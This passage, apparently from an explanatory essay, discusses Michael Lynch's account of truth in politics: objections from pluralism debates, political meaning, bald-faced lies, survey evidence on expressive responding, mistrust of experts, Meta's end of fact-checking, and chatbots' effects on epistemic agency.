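Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, agrees with Lynch that Peirce is important but thinks Lynch should have followed him further. In her view, a true belief on any subject is one that would never let us down, however much we investigated, though the way people investigate varies from subject to subject. She objects that pluralists multiply concepts of truth unnecessarily, that they take on an elaborate metaphysics, and that their position invites the suspicion that only correspondence is *real* truth and that whatever plays truth's role in ethics is just the best available substitute.

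The charge about concepts doesn't quite fit Lynch, who has one concept of truth that several properties can satisfy. The suspicion about real truth is more serious, because concordance is a kind of justification, though an exceptionally durable one. Lynch should also want to keep Misak's attractive idea that some questions may have no true answer. She thinks there may be no truth about which of several good charities should get her $1,000, although it would be wrong to give it to neo-Nazis. Many political questions could be like this. For example, there might be a truth about whether to tax carbon but none about whether the rate should be £50 or £55 a tonne.

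Horn also wants one kind of truth, but for him it is correspondence. He thinks "taxes should be lower" is either a moral claim or a claim about what would benefit people. Either way, it is true or false depending on how the world is. The evidence for political claims is different and often much harder to get, but evidence also varies in these ways among scientific claims. Horn adds that disagreement doesn't count against this view, because physicists disagree about quantum entanglement.

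Horn tests theories like Peirce's by asking whether a proposition could be false even if it still seemed true to people at the very end of inquiry, after they had applied every method as well as they could. If it could, Horn says, pragmatism is wrong. A claim about how many fish were in the Thames on a particular day in 1300 obviously could be. But this is less of a problem for Lynch, who doesn't explain claims about fish by concordance and who requires the reasons for a political claim to *be* true, not just seem true. To refute Lynch this way, Horn would have to say that "every adult citizen should be able to vote" could be false even with lasting, sufficient and true reasons behind it. It is hard to see what would make it false, unless inquiry had missed some reason on the other side. Lynch could then reply that noticing that reason would have been an improvement, and that the support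 for a true political claim has to survive all improvements.

Horn also complains that Lynch treats "The last U.S. Presidential election was rigged" differently from "It's raining in London right now" because the first is political. But the election claim doesn't fit Lynch's definition of a political proposition. In the 2024 paper, Lynch discusses a scientist whose testimony about climate change has a great deal of political meaning, and says its truth still depends only on the climate. By the same reasoning, the truth of a claim that officials altered the count depends only on what they did.

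One complication is that "rigged" can be partly a political judgment. Someone who calls an election rigged because its district boundaries are lopsided, though legal, is relying on a view about how elections should work. Another is that Lynch may be extending his approach to the past. In the abstract of a keynote lecture (Lynch 2026, in *Truth and History*), he promises an account of historical truth that "partially validates" Orwell's radical idea that whoever controls the present controls the past itself. If the truth about past events depends in some way on the present, Horn's example is harder to dismiss.

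Horn doesn't identify which features of the world make "taxes should be lower" morally true, and he denies that a theory of truth has to identify them. Like Wyatt, he thinks Lynch's theory of truth includes something that belongs in a theory of politics or morality.

### Zerilli and the "therefore"

In a talk on her book, described in *Fact-checking will not solve the post-truth crisis in democracies* (McInerny, 2026), Linda Zerilli asked instead under what conditions democratic citizens commit themselves to certain truths. Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, she distinguishes the rules of evidence, which may show that something is true, from the further step "therefore I will submit". People take that step themselves, and Zerilli thinks they should notice that they are taking it. Citizens who agree about the facts can still disagree about what to do in response.

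She denies that this is relativism. She holds that people's opinions contain truth, which they have to draw out by talking to one another, because truth isn't "some higher force" outside their practices. At the same event, the political scientist Giulia Sissa suggested that the ancient Greek sophist Protagoras, who thought truth was relative to people and situations, would suit the project better than Socrates. Lynch couldn't accept Protagoras as a model, because if truth were relative to each community, a critic of the majority would have nothing to appeal to.

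Zerilli's point about "therefore" is clearly right for facts. A town can agree on how much its power station emits and still disagree about what to do. The point is less clearly right for political propositions. If the townspeople accept that they *should* close the power station, they already think they have reason to close it, and someone who replied "true, but why does that concern us?" would not have understood the claim. The townspeople would still have to decide who has the authority to close it, and what to do about neighbours who think they are wrong.

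## What undermines truth in politics, and where do digital media and AI come in?

Even if political claims can be true, people often make them for reasons that have little to do with truth. Lynch explains this with the idea of political meaning, the political associations that a community attaches to a word, object or act, regardless of any literal meaning. In a *Psychology Today* article that the University of Connecticut quotes, he writes that political meaning is "all about perception". In much of the United States in 2020, for example, people thought they could tell from a face mask how its wearer voted.

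The same claim can have different political meanings in different communities. Saying that the climate is warming may be small talk among climate scientists but a provocation in a town that depends on a coal mine.

According to Shaliakhina, Lynch uses political meaning to explain why real politics is coming to resemble that of the Twitbookians, who post only what suits their own side. He thinks that someone who shares a meme or endorses a slogan is more likely to be showing loyalty to a group than stating a belief. He calls this performative politics and thinks social media has encouraged it. Many memes don't state anything. If a man shares a picture of a senator in a clown wig, asking him for evidence misses the point. He may still be committed to opposing the senator, meaning he is willing to act on that view and speak up for it.

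One of the book's examples is "critical race theory", a term for the study of racism in legal and social structures. The activist Christopher Rufo helped turn the term into a slogan detached from this meaning. In March 2021 he wrote on Twitter that he wanted the public to connect the phrase with anything crazy they read in the newspaper. A parent who then told a school board that she opposed critical race theory might know nothing about the scholarship, but everyone in the room would know which side she was on.

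That parent may also sincerely believe that her son's school teaches him to feel guilty for being white, and this belief is either true or false. A remark can have political meaning and still express what the speaker thinks. To find out whether people believe what they post, researchers have to study the people as well as the posts.

### Bullshit, lies and bald-faced lies

Someone who posts slogans without caring whether they are true is close to what the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter. In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005, Frankfurt argued that liars must pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it, while bullshitters don't care what is true. His example is a Fourth of July speaker who talks about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The speaker wants the audience to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to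 deceive them about American history, and he doesn't care whether the Founders had divine guidance. Lynch discussed the idea in *On Bullshit in Politics*, an episode of a New Books Network podcast series on Frankfurt's work. The Twitbookians would be an odd case of bullshitting because they mostly hide their indifference to truth from themselves, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitters hide it from other people.

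In his 2021 chapter, Lynch is more concerned with the bald-faced political lie, which he defines as openly asserting something that almost anyone can see is false. It is like telling someone standing next to you in pouring rain that it isn't raining. A minister who secretly took a bribe and denies it, by contrast, is telling an ordinary lie and hopes to be believed. Lynch doubts that bald-faced lies are mainly meant to deceive, because politicians have better ways of doing that, such as spin and planted stories. He also doubts that they are jokes, since politicians often call them jokes only when they need an excuse.

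Lynch compares the bald-faced liar to a football player who runs out of bounds with the ball, hears the whistle and insists he was in bounds. He shows contempt for the referee, the other team and perhaps the idea that the rules apply to him, without fooling anyone. In a normal game the referee would throw him out. But if he owns the field, he can make everyone play on as if he had never stepped out, while his fans cheer and say nobody can trust the video. The other team may then start ignoring the rules too. A powerful liar in politics can similarly get people to treat a falsehood as true, though it remains false. The political equivalents of the game's rules are those that help people find out what is true, such as the rule that reporters should have more than one source.

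Shaliakhina reports a similar idea in the book's final chapter, where the first threat is the "grand, shameless lie", which people in power tell systematically to demonstrate their strength.

### The inauguration photographs

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs clearly showed a smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults about a photograph of each crowd. They asked half of the respondents which photograph came from which inauguration. They asked the other half only which photograph had more people in it. The percentages who answered wrongly were:

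| Question | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People who had never seen the photographs could get the first question wrong by guessing in their candidate's favour, but anyone could answer the second by looking. Schaffner and Luks therefore concluded that some Trump supporters knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to support him. Lynch accepts this and takes the survey as evidence that people can adopt a bald-faced lie to express who they are. He says that Trump supporters were six times as likely as the others to choose the emptier photograph. That is about right, but the comparison leaves out that about 85 per cent of Trump supporters didn't choose it.

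Lynch doesn't mention the first question, and its result is awkward for his argument. Some of the 41 per cent were probably guessing, but others may have believed Spicer. If so, one of the best-known bald-faced lies of recent years also deceived people who hadn't seen the evidence, as an ordinary lie would.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the survey more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, though smaller. But the photographs are unusual because it is hard to be sincerely wrong about them. To test sincerity with most political falsehoods, researchers have to see whether people change their answers when given a reason to be accurate, such as a payment for each correct answer. Across several dozen American studies, methods like this narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by only about a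 quarter on average. Researchers have found little sign that people who say the 2020 presidential election was stolen are only pretending to think so. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports evidence that partisan disagreements about the economy after Trump's return to power may also have been sincere.

So most people who endorse their party's falsehoods probably believe them. It isn't obvious whether this is worse than pretending. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, describe a view that insincere answers are "good news for democracy", because people who know the facts can still act on them. For example, a man who tells a pollster that the economy is collapsing might buy a house the next day. Lynch has reason to be less optimistic, since someone can know the facts and still vote or protest out of commitment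 to the falsehood. Better information might also change the minds of people who are sincerely wrong, but it won't help someone who already knows the right answer and refuses to give it.

### Mistrust of experts

People also have to trust the source of information. In the 2021 chapter, Lynch describes "epistemic disagreement," in which people disagree about the facts and about which sources and methods to trust. These disagreements are hard to settle because people can't defend their most basic methods of reasoning without relying on them. Lynch thinks they are common, but his argument only requires people to *think* they are common. He cites research suggesting that ordinary Americans of both parties would support many of the same policies, even though each party increasingly sees the other as untrustworthy. In the spring of 2020, Fox News and CNN each presented their own experts on COVID-19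 and derided the other side's methods.

Lynch thinks this kind of mistrust can turn into cynicism. If Ann and Bob each think the other relies on bad sources, neither will trust the other's experts. When enough people distrust each other this way, they may conclude that nobody is an expert on a subject and that there is no reliable way to find out the truth about it. They will then see little point in protecting research or the press, and the public will settle its arguments without facts.

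The step from mistrust to cynicism is doubtful, because Ann could distrust Bob's experts and trust her own even more. Lynch treats this as another threat, intellectual arrogance, the belief that your own side already knows and has nothing to learn. A thorough cynic could not be arrogant in this way, since she would think that nobody knows. But Ann can easily be cynical about epidemiologists and certain that a podcast host is right. She would then be prone to accept a bald-faced lie from her own side and dismiss anyone who corrected it.

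Politicians can encourage this kind of mistrust. When the climate scientist in Lynch's 2024 paper testifies to a committee, one official calls the evidence inconclusive, accuses her of "playing politics" and says she doesn't know what she is talking about. Lynch answers that the political meaning of her testimony doesn't prove the official right.

### Epistemic colonization

A society can also miss the truth by ignoring the people who know it. Lynch calls this epistemic colonization, and Shaliakhina reports that it is the second threat in the book's final chapter. His examples are bans on teaching the history of racism and disregard for the voices of poor communities, whose experiences society never counts as knowledge.

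The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, illustrates the problem. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained about the colour and smell of the water, and officials told them it was safe. The officials backed down in 2015, after outside researchers had found lead in the water and a local paediatrician had shown that more children had high blood lead levels. The residents had been right that something was wrong, but officials gave their reports little weight until scientists confirmed them.

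Fact-checkers can't do much about epistemic colonization, because it often involves no false statements. It still fails to show citizens the respect that Lynch thinks democracies owe them. A ban on teaching about racism, for example, could deny them concepts they need to understand public problems.

However, parents who believe that a vaccine caused their child's autism also complain that officials ignore their experience. Lynch needs to distinguish them from the residents of Flint without saying that only the residents deserved a hearing. He can say that both groups deserved one, and that scientists then investigated both claims and confirmed only the one about the water. Respecting people as reasoners means taking their reports seriously enough to check them, but it doesn't require agreeing with them if the evidence goes the other way.

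### Meta and the fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta said it would stop using outside organisations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Local News Initiative's *Deserted By Fact-Checking* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that the fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. According to ABC News' *No more fact-checking for Meta*, many professional fact-checkers thought the company was bowing to Trump, who was about to take office again.

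Lynch objected in *Psychology Today* that Meta's decision was "a blow against the very idea of fact-checking". If Meta thought its checkers were unreliable, it could have looked for better ones. Instead, it said that a programme intended to inform had too often become a tool to censor, which makes it sound as if correcting people were itself the problem.

Scientific American quotes a better argument from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global-affairs officer. He said that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these had affected what some of them chose to check and how. Lynch's idea of political meaning is a partial reply to this. A fact-check of a politician will always have political meaning, but that doesn't make it biased. The idea doesn't address Kaplan's point about what gets checked, though. If checkers examined ten statements by one party for every one by the other, the overall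 impression could be misleading even if every verdict were correct. That would be a good reason to change how they choose statements, but not to stop checking them.

In the United States, Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes. Users write corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Rorty might have approved, since the system relies on agreement between people with different views. Lynch could accept it too if comparing the notes with the facts showed that such agreement was a good guide to the truth.

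### Knowing more and understanding less

*On Truth in Politics* seems to say little about AI. Shaliakhina mentions AI mainly when discussing the remedies, where Lynch recommends using it responsibly. Lynch has said more about AI elsewhere, including in his talk "AI, Rights, and Epistemic Agency" at the University of Connecticut on 9 October 2025.

The University of Connecticut Humanities Institute's *The Oracle of Chatbot with Michael Lynch* summarises a talk in which Lynch treats people's capacity to make plans and decisions as the foundation of human rights. He is most concerned about how chatbots will affect epistemic agency, a person's capacity to find things out and form beliefs for themselves. A chatbot can extend this capacity as long as people use it as a tool, much as a telescope extends their sight. Lynch thinks the situation gets much more complicated when the chatbot is no longer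 just a tool.

Murray (2025), in *AI Across the Atlantic*, quotes Lynch as saying of AI, "We know more facts; but we understand less." Lynch raised this worry in his 2016 book *The Internet of Us* and now applies it to chatbots. He connects it with unquestioning trust, and says that the more people rely on AI to figure things out for them, the less reflective and creative they become.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a plan to borrow money for a new school would raise her taxes, and it correctly answers that it would, by about $90 a year. If a neighbour then says that repairing the old school would be cheaper, she may not know how to reply. She knows enough to vote but not enough to deliberate, and deliberation is what Lynch means by democratic politics. But she could also ask the chatbot about repairs, and might then understand the plan better than her neighbours do. People have also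 always taken most of their facts on trust. Lynch's worry therefore applies to one way of using AI, and how much it matters depends on how many people use AI that way.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly complains that people often treat chatbots' fluent output as authoritative knowledge. This is especially risky when the output is wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the evidence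 they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for Lynch, because Twitbookians would not have changed their minds in response to evidence.

### Epistemic infrastructure

Lynch's main remedy is massive investment in epistemic infrastructure, the institutions through which a society finds out and passes on what is true. Shaliakhina mentions schools and independent journalism, and *Can Politics and Truth Coexist?*, Skeptic's introduction to a podcast interview with Lynch, lists a renewed commitment to science and history. The remedy follows from his view that a democracy must give its citizens fair access to reliable social-epistemic practices, since people need schools, laboratories and newspapers to carry them out.

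Shaliakhina objects that Lynch never fully explains how this could work when the institutions he relies on are being deliberately dismantled. A government that benefits from shameless lies has little reason to pay for institutions that expose them. In July 2025, for example, the US Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had set aside for public broadcasting.

Lynch could reply that he is describing what a democracy should do, and that a government's refusal to do it doesn't make it a bad idea. Some of the infrastructure also doesn't depend on national governments, since American states and towns run most schools and readers can pay for newspapers. But the mistrust Lynch describes would be a problem even if the money were available. Someone who thinks public radio favors the other side won't trust it more because its budget has doubled, and may take the increase as proof of bias. Schools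 look more promising, because children can learn to check a source before they choose a party. Yet whoever controls the schools also decides what students don't learn, as the bans on teaching the history of racism show.
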